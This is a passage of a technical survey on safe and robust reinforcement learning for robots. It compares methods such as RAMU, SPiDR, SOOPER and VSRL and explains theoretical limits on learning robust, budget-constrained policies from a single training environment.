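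All five tasks are simulated with deterministic physics. The percentages also depend on the range of physical changes tested, and smaller changes would probably make every method look safer. An 87% share of safe outcomes therefore can't be read as the chance that a policy will be safe on a real machine.

Five training runs per task are also few. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained standard safe methods 20 times on each of eight simulated tasks to measure how the number of runs affects the results. The 95% confidence interval for a method's final score typically extended about 40% either side of the average with three runs and 22% with five, and further runs narrowed it only slowly. On two tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20, because the first few runs happened to agree. The tasks differ from Queeney's, but the results suggest that small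 differences, such as the one between RAMU's reward and OTP's, mean little. The gap between 51% and 87% is much harder to attribute to chance.

### SPiDR and RAMU in later tests

When As and colleagues introduced SPiDR, they tested RAMU again. They used four tasks from the Real-World RL Suite, three of which had been in the earlier experiment, and often changed several physical properties at once. SPiDR and RAMU performed about equally well, which is a good result for RAMU because it trained in only one simulated environment, while SPiDR trained in many.

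Domain randomization failed on all four tasks in the tests by As and colleagues, despite its 76% in the earlier experiment. These tests changed properties that training had held fixed, so the version they used resembles the one that varied the wrong parameter and was safe in only 55% of cases.

The methods performed differently on the simulated race car, where only the test simulator had realistic tyre forces. SPiDR clearly outperformed RAMU and was the only method that stayed within the safety budget. RAMU changes recorded data by percentages, which may be a poor substitute for a physical effect that never appears in that data.

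On the real Go1, SPiDR completed every trial, while RAMU's success rate was 12%, with a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. Two standard errors above that rate is only about 22%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

### Could better tuning have saved RAMU?

On the robot, RAMU ran with its default settings, which Queeney and Benosman had chosen for their simulated tasks. As and colleagues, however, adjusted SPiDR's penalty weight using trials on the real machines, and on the race car they compared four weights as well as no penalty. A similar search over the size of RAMU's edits might have produced a better policy.

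General learning settings can matter even more than a method's own safety settings. On a task where an agent pushes a block past hazards, Tomilin and colleagues changed one setting that limits how far each update can move the policy. The reward of three methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, overtaking a fourth method that had been ahead of them. For several methods, safety cost stayed near the limit across most settings, so poor tuning hurt performance more than safety. RAMU's problem on the Go1 was also one of performance, since it failed to do the task at all.

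But the results for domain randomization are evidence against tuning as the main explanation. The method has no safety penalty to adjust, yet it lost only about as much reward as SPiDR on the Go1. Unlike RAMU, both methods trained in many simulated environments, which fits the explanation that As and colleagues favour.

Variety might matter so much for a walking robot because it lets the robot practice recovering when a leg responds more weakly than usual. An agent trained in many simulators gets that practice in every rollout, but RAMU's robot never does because RAMU edits only the records. Running RAMU with randomized simulators, and then with larger and smaller edits, would show how much each explanation contributes.

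RAMU's designers emphasise training on the real system, where the robot would learn its own true physics and RAMU would only have to cover later changes, such as wear or a heavier load. The retest was harder, because the Go1 policies had to cope with every difference between a simulator and a physical robot at once. Their falls are strong evidence against using RAMU by itself for sim-to-real transfer, but much weaker evidence against using it to train on the robot. OTP also learns from a single environment and might have the same weakness, but As and colleagues did not test it.

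### What newer benchmarks measure

A 2026 comparison by Tomilin and colleagues provides better evidence on the standard solvers that the robust methods build on. It covered seven safe methods on eight tasks at three difficulty levels, for 24 settings, with ten training runs for each. No method was best in every setting. A Lagrangian method met the budget in 96% of the settings but earned the highest safe reward in only two. P3O, which raises its penalty on cost when the policy breaks the constraint, earned the highest safe reward in eight settings but met the budget in only 71%. CRPO, the solver used in the main comparison of OTP and RAMU, met the budget in 58% of settings overall and 38% at the hardest level.

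These policies were tested in the same kind of environment they were trained in, so altered physics did not cause the failures. A solver that cannot stay within its budget even under familiar conditions is a poor basis for a robust method.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested how policies perform when conditions change, using simulated people with diabetes instead of robots. The policies recommend insulin doses and meals. Each policy was trained on one patient and then tested on others whose bodies responded differently. The main measure was the share of time that a patient's blood sugar stayed within a healthy range.

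Seven of the eight standard solvers kept the training patient in range 83% to 89% of the time, above the 80% target. With unseen patients, all seven fell below the target, to between 74% and 78%. The eighth did badly with every patient. Each of the seven lost at least eight percentage points on unseen patients, but they differed from one another there by less than four, so choosing a different standard solver would have recovered little of the loss. Kwon and colleagues did not include OTP, RAMU or adversarial training, so their results cannot show whether those methods would have done better.

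Some recent work also records harm during training. Tomilin and colleagues, for example, report how far each method exceeds its constraint while it learns. But their runs last 500 million steps, which would take a robot receiving 20 commands per second about 290 days of continuous driving. The totals are therefore more informative about learning in simulators than on a warehouse floor.

*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the number of safety violations during training and the point by which 90% of them had occurred. Violations became much less frequent later in training. The paper gives no matching figures for the competing methods because their formulations do not allow for this kind of violation, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods.

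Such timing figures would help anyone planning to train on a real machine. If nine in ten of the warehouse robot's collisions came in the first week, the team could clear the floor of people and drive the robot with empty bins for that week. They would need to keep those precautions in place all year if the same number of collisions were spread over a year.

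## Does theory allow robustness from a single training environment?

OTP did well on five simulated tasks, but theory shows that for some problems no algorithm can learn a robust policy by acting in a single training environment, however long it trains.

### Three ways to get data

Theoretical papers differ in how the learner gets data about the training environment. With a generative model, the learner can sample what happens after any action in any state. With a fixed dataset, it receives records that someone else collected, and the proofs assume "good coverage", meaning the records include the situations that will matter at deployment. With interactive data collection, the learner runs a policy from a starting state, sees only what happens along the way, and then chooses its next policy. A simulator that always starts in the same position and runs forward allows only interactive data collection.

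In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024), Lu, Zhong and colleagues point out that earlier proofs about robust learning typically assumed a generative model or a dataset with good coverage, while successful practical methods mostly learn by interaction. They ask whether the proofs can be extended to learning by interaction.

Their uncertainty set, like Jiao and Li's, lets an opponent redirect a limited share of the probability after every action. The limit ρ applies to the total variation distance, the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. The opponent may send that share to any state, including one that never follows the action in training.

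### A state that training never reaches

Lu and colleagues' example has two states, good and bad, and each run lasts three steps. Each step earns a reward of 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state. In training, every run starts in the good state and stays there. From the bad state, one action leads back to the good state with probability *p* and the other with a lower probability *q*. The example has two versions, which differ only in which action has probability *p*.

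For the warehouse robot, the good state could be normal driving and the bad state a skid. Braking is the better way out of a skid in one warehouse, and steering is better in the other. The floor stays dry throughout training, so the robot never skids, and its records from the two warehouses look the same.

In the worst environment in the set, the robot starts to skid with probability ρ at each step. With ρ = 0.1, *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5, choosing the wrong action in a skid lowers the expected reward by ρ(*p* − *q*) = 0.04 per run. The robot can only guess which action is right. If it tosses a coin, it loses 0.02 per run on average in both warehouses, and any other rule loses more in one of them. Further training doesn't help, because more dry laps add no information about skids.

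The theorem states this in terms of robust regret over *K* training runs:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[V^{*}(s_1) - V^{\pi_k}(s_1)\right].$$

Here *V*^π(*s*₁) is the expected total reward of policy π in its worst environment, starting from state *s*₁, and *V*\* is the highest such value any policy can achieve. The policies run in the training environment, but the regret is calculated from each policy's value in its worst environment.

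Lu and colleagues extend the example to longer runs and prove that every interactive learner has an expected regret of at least order ρ*HK* on one of two problems, where *H* is the number of steps in a run. If a learner approached the best robust policy, its regret would grow more slowly than *K*. Here the average shortfall per run stays at order ρ*H* no matter how large *K* becomes.

They call the cause the "curse of support shift" (the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with non-zero probability). The difficulty remains even if training can reach the bad state, but does so very rarely. If a robot has a 2^(−*H*) chance of skidding at each step of an *H*-step run, then with 30-step runs it would need tens of millions of runs on average to see one skid.

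A generative model removes the difficulty because the learner can sample the skid directly. Twenty samples of each action would usually be enough to tell 0.9 from 0.5. A dataset also works if it contains enough skids. Lu and colleagues compare what each kind of access requires when the uncertainty set is defined by total variation distance.

| Data access | Data needed for a robust policy, ignoring constants and logarithms |
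|---|---|
| Generative model | min{*H*, 1/ρ} · *H*²*SA*/ε² |
| Dataset with good coverage | *C* · *H*⁴*S*²*A*/ε² |
| Interaction with the training environment | Intractable in general |

*S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the shortfall in reward that the user will accept, and *C* grows as the dataset's coverage gets worse. In the first row, *H* stands for 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that matter in a discounted problem.

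Jiao and Li's algorithm does not contradict the theorem, because their bound on how much data it needs is infinite for a robot that never skids.

### When a fail state removes the difficulty

Interactive learning becomes possible again if some state has a robust value of zero:

$$\min_{s} V^{*}(s) = 0.$$

Lu and colleagues call this the vanishing minimal value assumption. Rewards in their setting are never negative, so zero is the lowest possible value. The simplest case is a fail state, which earns no reward and cannot be left. For example, a robot that has tipped over delivers no more bins in that run, whatever commands it receives. Lu and colleagues also apply the idea to stock control, where the fail state is an emergency that begins when unfilled orders pass a threshold.

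The assumption helps because the opponent does the most damage by shifting probability to the worst state. If that state is a skid, the robot has to know how to get out of it. But if the worst state is one where the robot is lying on its side, every action there is worth zero, so there is nothing to learn about it and the learner can work out the worst case from outcomes it has seen.

Lu and colleagues prove that this holds in general. For any value function *V* whose minimum is zero,

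$$\inf_{q:\,\mathrm{TV}(q,p)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_q[V] \;=\; (1-\rho)\inf_{q:\;q(s')\,\le\, p(s')/(1-\rho)}\mathbb{E}_q[V],$$

where *p* is the training environment's distribution over next states. The set on the right contains only next states that can occur in training.

An engineer could also start from such a set and limit how much more likely each outcome can become. Lu and colleagues show that their algorithm can handle this version too, but only if the limit is no higher than 1/γ. With γ = 0.9, a wheel slip that happens at 1% of corners in training could happen at up to about 1.1% of them, and a skid that never happens in training would remain impossible.

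The fail state makes learning easier partly because the guaranteed reward is low. In the worst environment, the robot tips over with probability ρ at every step. With ρ = 0.1 and one unit of reward per step, even the best policy would earn only about 10 units in a 100-step run. A policy that handles skids badly could still earn that much on a wet floor. The assumption also covers only reward. A robot that tips over in an empty aisle and one that falls on a person both earn nothing afterwards, so a separate safety budget is still needed.

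### The optimistic algorithm and its bound

Lu and colleagues' algorithm, OPROVI-TV, estimates transition probabilities by counting the transitions observed so far, and computes an upper and a lower estimate of each action's robust value. The gap between the two estimates includes a bonus that shrinks as the robot tries that action in that state more often. The robot chooses the action with the highest upper estimate, so it tends to try unfamiliar actions. After *K* runs, the algorithm returns one of its *K* policies at random.

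Under the zero-value assumption, it finds a policy within ε of the best robust value after a number of runs of order

$$\min\{H, 1/\rho\}\cdot\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

This bound has the same form as the one for a generative model. At ρ = 0 it becomes *H*³*SA*/ε², the best possible rate for ordinary reinforcement learning. Learning takes less data when the uncertainty set is larger, because an opponent who can end the run with probability ρ at every step leaves only about 1/ρ steps that matter.

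In theory papers, "efficient" means that the data requirement grows polynomially, but it can still be large. With 100 states, 5 actions, 20 steps, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the formula gives eight million runs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

### Rare states and the success of single-environment methods

Most real problems lie somewhere between a state that training never reaches and one that it visits all the time. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, measure this with the supremal visitation ratio:

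$$C_{vr} = \sup_{\pi,h,s}\frac{q^{\pi}_h(s)}{d^{\pi}_h(s)}.$$

The denominator is the probability that policy π is in state *s* at step *h* in training, and the numerator is the same probability in the policy's worst environment. If the robot is skidding at step *h* in 1% of training runs and 5% of runs in the worst environment, the ratio for that state is 5. If it is skidding at that step in only one training run in a million, and still in 5% of runs in the worst environment, the ratio is 50,000.

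In He and colleagues' upper bound, the number of runs grows in proportion to *C*_vr. They also prove a lower bound on regret of order √(*C*_vr *K*), so no algorithm can avoid the dependence. In a small simulated problem with a fixed number of training runs, the learned policy got worse as *C*_vr rose. Their results don't need a fail state, and they cover uncertainty sets based on other distances, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *ORVIT* (2025) also studies interactive learning with such sets, and *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) extends this kind of learning to problems too large for a table of states.

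The ratio may explain why RAMU and OTP did well in simulated tests despite the hardness theorem. This is an inference, since neither He and colleagues nor the RAMU and OTP teams measured the ratio on those tasks. The theorem shows that some problems defeat every interactive learner, but many others may not. The tests lengthened poles and made robots' bodies longer or denser, which are fairly mild changes. An untrained walker stumbles constantly, so by the end of training it has probably visited most of the states a heavier body would put it in.

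The uncertainty sets also differ. An opponent limited by total variation distance can move the robot anywhere, while RAMU and OTP change a recorded movement by a few percent, so the altered states lie close to states the robot has visited. A neural network can often generalise between such states, but in Lu and colleagues' example, experience of the good state gives no information about the bad one.

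If this explanation is right, mistakes early in training help make the final policy robust. Queeney and colleagues suspected something similar when the Lagrangian solver explored less safely than CRPO but produced safer policies. A robot that avoided every skid during training would have a higher visitation ratio and learn less about wet floors. Safe exploration could then make deployment less safe, unless the robot gets information about skids from another source.

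### What a safety budget adds

The hardness theorem concerns reward, but its argument also applies to cost. Suppose each step of a skid costs 1 and the safety budget is 0.22 per run. With the same probabilities as before, the better action has an expected cost of 0.21 in the worst environment, and the other has 0.25. The robot stays within budget only if it picks the better action at least three times in four. No single policy can do that in both warehouses, and the robot can't tell from the training data which warehouse it is in.

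The difficulty disappears when the training and deployment environments are the same. A state that the robot can hardly ever reach in training is then equally rare in use, so not knowing what to do there costs little. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove that interaction is then as good as a generative model, up to constants and logarithms. Their algorithm returns a policy within ε of the best reward after a number of runs of order

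$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ if it may exceed the budget by } \varepsilon, \qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{ if it may not exceed it at all.}$$

The first bound is the same as for a problem with no budget. The second contains the Slater constant ζ, which is the gap between the budget and the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve. With *H* = 20 and ζ = 2, strict compliance needs about 100 times as much data.

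The algorithm needs the extra data to maintain a safety margin. To avoid exceeding the budget because of estimation errors, it aims for a budget that is lower by Δ. One way to meet this lower budget is to use the safest possible policy in a share Δ/ζ of runs, giving up at most *H* units of reward in each. The loss is therefore at most *H*Δ/ζ, and setting Δ = ζε/(2*H*) keeps it within ε/2. A small ζ makes this margin small, so the algorithm has to estimate costs very precisely.

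*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) had already proved that the 1/ζ² factor is unavoidable even with a generative model. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same factor when the goal is long-run average reward. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) notes that ζ is hard to estimate in practice. An underestimate also works, but it requires more data.

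Even the strict version is weaker than its name suggests, because it only requires the returned policy's average cost to meet the budget. That policy is a random mixture of all the policies used in training. Liu and colleagues also bound how far costs exceed the budget during training, but their measure lets runs below budget offset runs above it.

### Robustness and a budget together

A robust CMDP combines both difficulties. Papers such as *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) bound the number of policy updates an algorithm needs, but not the amount of data needed for each update. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) bound the amount of data in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*. For total variation sets, their algorithm needs on the order of *SAH*⁵/ε² samples to keep the worst-case violation below ε.

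They also show that a policy based only on the current state can be worse than one that remembers past costs. For example, a robot that has hit nothing during its shift can risk a faster route than one that has already used up its budget. Their algorithm therefore adds the remaining budget to the state.

The result requires a generative model, and Ganguly and Ghosh call removing that requirement "highly nontrivial". Unvisited states can also make their reward guarantee empty. The guarantee compares the learned policy with policies that meet the safety requirement on every path the opponent can create. With a total variation set, the opponent can move the robot into any state, so there may be no such policy. Sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence avoid this by excluding next states that never occur in training.

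*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) presents a method that learns a robust and safe policy through interaction. But during training, the learner also controls an adversary and runs its own policy against it. The adversary supplies the missing data by pushing the robot into states it would not otherwise reach, which means the robot actually skids during training.

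They prove that the average regret and the average violation shrink towards zero. In the average violation, runs below budget do not offset runs above it. The proof assumes that small changes in state or action have limited effects, and that the learned model's estimates of its own error are reliable. The bound contains a factor *C*^*H*, where *C* is greater than 1 and depends on how sensitive the dynamics and policies are. At *C* = 2 and *H* = 20, this factor is about a million.

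On two small simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and keeping a pendulum upright, the method stayed within its cost limit under attack. A version without the constraint exceeded the limit on both tasks.

Both this method and the one by Liu and colleagues explore by using optimistic estimates of the safety and reward of unfamiliar actions. Liu and colleagues subtract a bonus from the estimated cost of actions that the agent has rarely tried. Without a known safe policy to start from, a robot that learned this way might have to drive off the loading dock to learn that the edge is dangerous.

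## What must an agent already have in order to learn safely in the real world?

An agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot avoid every unsafe trial, because its first action is a guess. Suppose the warehouse robot can go left or right on a loading dock, and the edge is to the left in one warehouse and to the right in another. With no data to tell the warehouses apart, the robot is equally likely to go left in both, so its chance of falling is at least 50% in one of them.

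The robot could avoid the fall by standing still, but only someone who already knew that standing still is safe could tell it to. Stopping is safe for a wheeled robot on a flat floor, but a drone that stops its motors falls. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that safe exploration without prior knowledge is "generally ill-posed", because nobody can certify any policy as safe without assuming something about the dynamics.

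The knowledge an agent needs to learn safely can take the form of a safe policy, a partial model of the environment or a filter that blocks dangerous actions. It can also come from records of past accidents or from people who step in. Methods differ in how much of this knowledge they need and how easily an engineer could check it.

### SAILR: a backup policy that takes over

Wagener and colleagues begin with a backup policy that is safe from the robot's starting position. It doesn't have to do the task, so for the warehouse robot it could just brake. Their algorithm, SAILR, lets an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm propose actions and switches to the backup policy when a proposed action is too risky.

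Write *F*(*s*, *a*) for the estimated chance of failure after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the backup policy μ from then on. SAILR blocks the action if

$$F(s,a) - F(s,\mu) > \eta,$$

where *F*(*s*, μ) is the risk of using the backup straight away and η is a small tolerance. The difference on the left is the action's "advantage", its extra risk compared with the backup.

Suppose η is 0.02 and the backup is to brake at once. Near a shelf, braking has a 1% chance of ending in a collision and a fast turn has a 4% chance. The turn adds 3 percentage points of risk, which is more than η allows, so the backup takes over. In a skid, braking might fail 60% of the time and steering 55%, so SAILR lets the robot steer. A rule that blocked every action with a risk above 2% would also block steering and leave the robot to brake, which is riskier in a skid.

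The learning algorithm treats an intervention as the end of the run, with a reward of −1. After a real failure, the agent's reward is zero from then on, so being blocked is worse for it than failing. The agent therefore learns to avoid interventions, and the algorithm needs no Lagrange multiplier or other constrained solver.

Wagener and colleagues prove that the discounted chance of failure during training is at most

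$$F_0 + \frac{\eta + \sigma}{1-\gamma},$$

where *F*₀ is the estimated risk of following the backup from the start and σ allows for errors in *F* at each step. With η = 0 and an exact estimate, the robot is at least as safe as its backup policy. But small tolerances add up over a run. At γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.02 adds 2 to a probability, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. Keeping the extra risk below one percentage point requires η + σ to be at most 0.0001.

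The guarantee also covers the finished policy after engineers remove the intervention rule, but the bound grows by ε, the gap between the learned policy's total reward and the best possible total reward in the modified problem. Removing the rule has no effect on an agent that has solved that problem perfectly, because it never triggers an intervention.

This kind of safety can reduce reward, because the agent never learns what would have happened after a blocked action. If the best safe policy would trigger an intervention with probability *P*, the learned policy may lose up to 2*P*/(1 − γ) in reward, plus ε. At γ = 0.99 and *P* = 10%, that is 20 out of a possible 100. Wendl and colleagues also object that SAILR's theory gives no conditions under which interventions become rare as training continues.

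Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a simulated point robot, whose backup slowed it down, and on a simulated running robot that had to keep part of its body within a range of heights. On the running robot, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the constrained methods it was compared with. One version of SAILR used a simple rule based on the robot's predicted height after the next action. This version had no violations during training, but the policies it learned were consistently unsafe once the rule was removed.

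The SAILR paper suggests that the simple rule may sometimes have left the agent with no permitted action. In such a state the agent gets the penalty whatever it does, so it may as well collect reward on the way there. SAILR's rule avoids this because at least one available action is always as safe as the backup. A version that planned several steps ahead was safe during and after training.

### SOOPER: spending the budget before falling back

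A backup that only brakes protects the robot, but the robot can't learn from it how to deliver bins. Wendl and colleagues instead start from a safe policy, π̂, that already does the task, though cautiously and perhaps badly. Their algorithm, SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), uses π̂ both as a fallback and as a starting point for learning.

During each real run, the new policy stays in control as long as

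$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^{\tau}c(s_\tau,a_\tau) \;+\; \gamma^{t}\,Q_c^{\hat\pi}(s_t,a_t) \;<\; B.$$

The sum is the cost the robot has already incurred. The other term is a pessimistic estimate of the cost it will still incur if it takes the proposed action now and then follows the safe policy for the rest of the run. If the two terms together reach the budget *B*, the safe policy acts instead.

Suppose every second the robot spends within 20 centimetres of a shelf uses one unit of a 10-unit safety budget, ignoring discounting. The robot has used 6 units and could take a narrow shortcut. The pessimistic estimate for the shortcut and the cautious drive afterwards is 3 units, which would bring the total to 9, so the robot may go. Later it has used 8 units, and another shortcut would bring the estimated total to 11, so the safe policy takes over and drives down the wide aisle. This stays within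 the budget because the previous check already included the units needed to drive cautiously from here.

The robot can therefore visit places that the safe policy would avoid, as long as it can still get out without exceeding its risk limit. SAILR compares each action with the backup policy but does not track accumulated risk.

Calculating the pessimistic estimate exactly would mean searching for the worst of all the models that fit the data. SOOPER instead uses a single learned model and adds a penalty to the cost:

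$$c(s,a) + \lambda\,\lVert\sigma_n(s,a)\rVert,$$

where σ_*n* is the model's uncertainty after *n* episodes. In practice, Wendl and colleagues train several neural networks on the same data and measure how far their predictions differ. SPiDR likewise charges for disagreement between simulators, but SOOPER's penalty shrinks as real data accumulate.

### Exploring inside the learned model

The new policy does most of its learning in imagined rollouts, where collisions do no damage. Each episode proceeds as follows:

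1. Run the new policy on the real robot, with the safe policy ready to take over, and record what happens.
2. Refit the learned model to all the data so far.
3. Use the model to update the pessimistic cost of the safe policy.
4. Train the new policy in imagined rollouts, ending each one where the safe policy would take over.

When an imagined rollout ends in a handover to the safe policy, the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would earn from there. The agent therefore gains by avoiding the handover only if it can earn more than that estimate. When Wendl and colleagues removed these endings, costs stayed high in two tasks, because the agent could not learn in training that the safe policy would interrupt it on the real system.

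The agent also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. As in ordinary exploration, this encourages it to look for higher rewards, but it also helps the agent learn which policies are safe. The best policy may at first look too dangerous under the pessimistic estimate. Data from uncertain states that the agent can visit within the safety limit can show that this policy is safe, even if those states offer little reward. Some earlier methods explored for this purpose before starting on the task, so their performance could be arbitrarily poor during that phase.

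### What SOOPER's theorems assume

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy SOOPER runs during training keeps its expected cost within the budget. This guarantee requires a policy that meets the budget in every model plausible at the outset. It also requires the real dynamics to stay within the learned model's stated margin of error throughout training.

The other assumptions concern the environment. Random disturbances must follow a normal distribution, although Wendl and colleagues say the theory extends to a wider class. The dynamics, rewards and costs must change smoothly from one state to the next, and someone must know in advance how fast they can change and how complicated the dynamics can be. These conditions are hard to meet for a robot whose wheels can suddenly lose their grip.

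A further theorem bounds the total reward lost during learning, compared with the best safe policy, over *N* episodes:

$$R(N) \le O\left(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\right).$$

Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics from that many episodes. If Γ grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero, so the policy approaches the best safe one. Because of the exponent, doubling Γ multiplies the bound by about 11, and it takes 128 times as many episodes to bring the average loss back down.

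Disagreement among neural networks is not guaranteed to cover their errors, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the practical algorithm. In a pole-balancing task, a larger penalty weight λ made SOOPER satisfy its constraint more reliably but lowered its reward, so an engineer has to choose λ carefully. SOOPER also stayed within budget when Wendl and colleagues added random errors of up to an eighth of the full command range to its commands, although the theory does not cover this kind of noise.

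### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

In five simulated tasks, all the methods started from the same policy, trained under slightly wrong physics, and continued learning under the correct physics. SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training in all five. Its final performance matched or beat that of every competing method that also stayed within budget, including SAILR. In a separate test, it learned safely from camera images of a pole on a cart.

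The safe policy helped the agent learn as well as stay safe. In a navigation task, Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal, which made it harder to find. Agents whose new policy started from scratch did not learn the task within 200 episodes. SAILR with a hand-made braking backup stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER, even though its new policy had the same starting point.

Recorded data can replace the simulator at the start. Wendl and colleagues trained a cautious policy on two million recorded steps from a navigation task, without letting it act. They then improved it with SOOPER, which stayed within budget and outperformed the other methods.

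The hardware test of SOOPER used a remote-controlled car like the one in the SPiDR tests, with the goal behind three tyres. The starting policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled that policy's reward while keeping average cost within the budget throughout training. This is stronger evidence than a simulated test because delays and measurement errors affected every run, but testing a single car on one small course provides little evidence about rare accidents.

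They then repeated the experiment with a safe policy trained on about ten minutes of driving, recorded while the car ran the policy from the simulator. In the five simulated tasks, the starting policies came from SPiDR. All of these experiments therefore still relied on a simulator.

SOOPER makes the requirement easier to meet. The simulator only has to be good enough to produce a cautious policy, and the robot can learn faster routes from real data. But someone still has to justify the claim that the cautious policy is safe on the real floor. SOOPER cannot make up for a mistake there, because it falls back on this policy when things look dangerous.

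Its guarantee also covers only the environment in which it learns, and not next winter's floor.

### Testing a policy in many sampled models

Vignola and colleagues avoid the uncertainty penalty because they think it is often too cautious. Their algorithm samples *M* possible versions of the dynamics and accepts only policies that meet a slightly reduced budget in all of them. If one of the samples is close enough to reality, an accepted policy is also safe in the real environment. The agent explores only when the policy with the highest expected reward would not gather enough information by itself.

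The number of samples that guarantees a close match can be enormous:

$$M \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\left(1-e^{-d\,(b^2/2+\varphi)}\right)}.$$

Here *d* is the number of components in the state, *b* bounds the error of the initial model, and φ grows as the required match becomes closer. With *d* = 4, *b* = 2, φ = 3 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1.5 billion samples. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice. They used the method in simulation and on a real robot.

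The method requires at least one policy to stay below the budget by a fixed margin in every model that is plausible at the start, but it does not need a particular safe policy. As with SOOPER, the initial model and the bound on its error may come from a simulator or from recorded data.

### AlwaysSafe: a model of the part that matters for safety

An expert may understand the dangers of a task without being able to model the whole task. For example, a robot arm overheats if its motor runs too often, wherever the arm is going. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) therefore requires an exact model only of the features that affect the safety cost, and the agent learns everything else.

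With this partial model, the algorithm can compute a policy that uses only the safety-relevant features. It can also compute that policy's expected cost exactly, so the policy is safe from the first episode. The policy may perform poorly because it ignores features that matter only for reward, such as which shelf the next bin belongs on.

The algorithm also computes a policy that uses the full state and is optimistic about whatever the algorithm has not yet learned. Before running this policy, it calculates the policy's highest cost under any model that fits the data. If that exceeds the budget, the robot uses the simpler policy for another episode.

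A good policy tends to use the whole budget, so even slight uncertainty can keep it from ever passing this test. Simão and colleagues therefore have the algorithm lower its target budget and try again. With a budget of 3, a worst-case cost of 3.6 and their adjustment rate of 0.5, the next target is 2.7. The search ends when a policy passes the test under the original budget, or when no policy can meet the reduced target.

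A proof shows that, with high probability, no policy used during training exceeds the budget. The tests covered three small problems, the largest a grid of 24 squares, with 100 training runs each. Every version with a guarantee stayed within budget, but in the two problems that allowed a comparison, only the version with the adjustable target reached the best performance.

In the third problem, walking near a cliff, the expert has to supply a complete model of how the agent moves, because both coordinates of its position affect safety. The warehouse robot's case is similar, since its speed, load and grip all affect whether it hits a shelf.

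### VSRL: proofs about objects on a camera image

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the idea to agents that take camera images as input. Its system, VSRL, trains an object detector to find the objects that matter for safety. The designers need only one picture of each object and one background, which they combine into artificial training images.

A theorem prover then uses a simple model of how those objects move to check that the robot stays safe, however many actions it takes, if it starts in a safe state and follows certain rules. During training, VSRL checks each proposed action against the rules and replaces any forbidden action with a randomly chosen permitted one.

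Suppose the robot drives at two metres per second and can brake at two metres per second squared, so it needs one metre to stop. If the detector can be wrong by 10 centimetres, a shelf that appears to be 1.05 metres away might be only 0.95 metres away, so the robot must start braking before the shelf appears that close.

The proof applies only if the detector's error never exceeds a known limit, the robot starts in a safe state, and every permitted action leaves at least one permitted action for the next step. The models of motion and of what the agent can do must also include everything that can really happen. If the detector misses a box or the floor is too slippery for the assumed braking, the proof no longer guarantees safety, even if the theorem prover made no mistake.

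In four simulated tasks, VSRL had no safety violations during training. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm without safety constraints, had thousands.

| Task | Violations, PPO | Violations, VSRL | Reward, PPO | Reward, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting symbols on a grid | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Following another car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal past obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
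| Clearing up scattered pieces | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the last task, hitting an obstacle scatters more pieces for the agent to collect, so an agent without safety rules could earn reward by causing accidents. VSRL rules this out without changing the reward. But the images were simple and the hazards were known in advance, so zero violations here shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold.

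### Does a safety filter limit what the agent can learn?

VSRL's action check is a safety filter. Researchers often call a filter a "shield" if it is computed on a simplified version of the environment with a finite number of states. Many have assumed that blocking actions during training must lower final performance because the agent misses part of the environment.

Nguyen and colleagues disprove this for a perfect filter in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2026). Their safety requirement is stricter than an average budget, because the robot must never enter a failure state. A robot moving at two metres per second towards a shelf 50 centimetres away has not failed, but it can no longer stop in time. The filter must therefore keep the robot inside the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. A perfect filter leaves an action alone if it keeps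 the robot inside this set, and otherwise replaces it with one that does.

The filter can be treated as part of the environment, so that every action the agent proposes has a safe effect and no learning algorithm can cause a failure. Every safe policy also passes through the filter unchanged, so the best safe policy is still available. The highest reward in the filtered environment is therefore the highest that any safe policy can earn, and an algorithm that finds the best policy in ordinary problems will find a policy that earns it here.

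This is consistent with SAILR's possible loss of reward. A perfect filter never blocks an action that the best safe policy would take, but a filter that keeps the robot half a metre from every shelf when five centimetres would be enough may block the best route.

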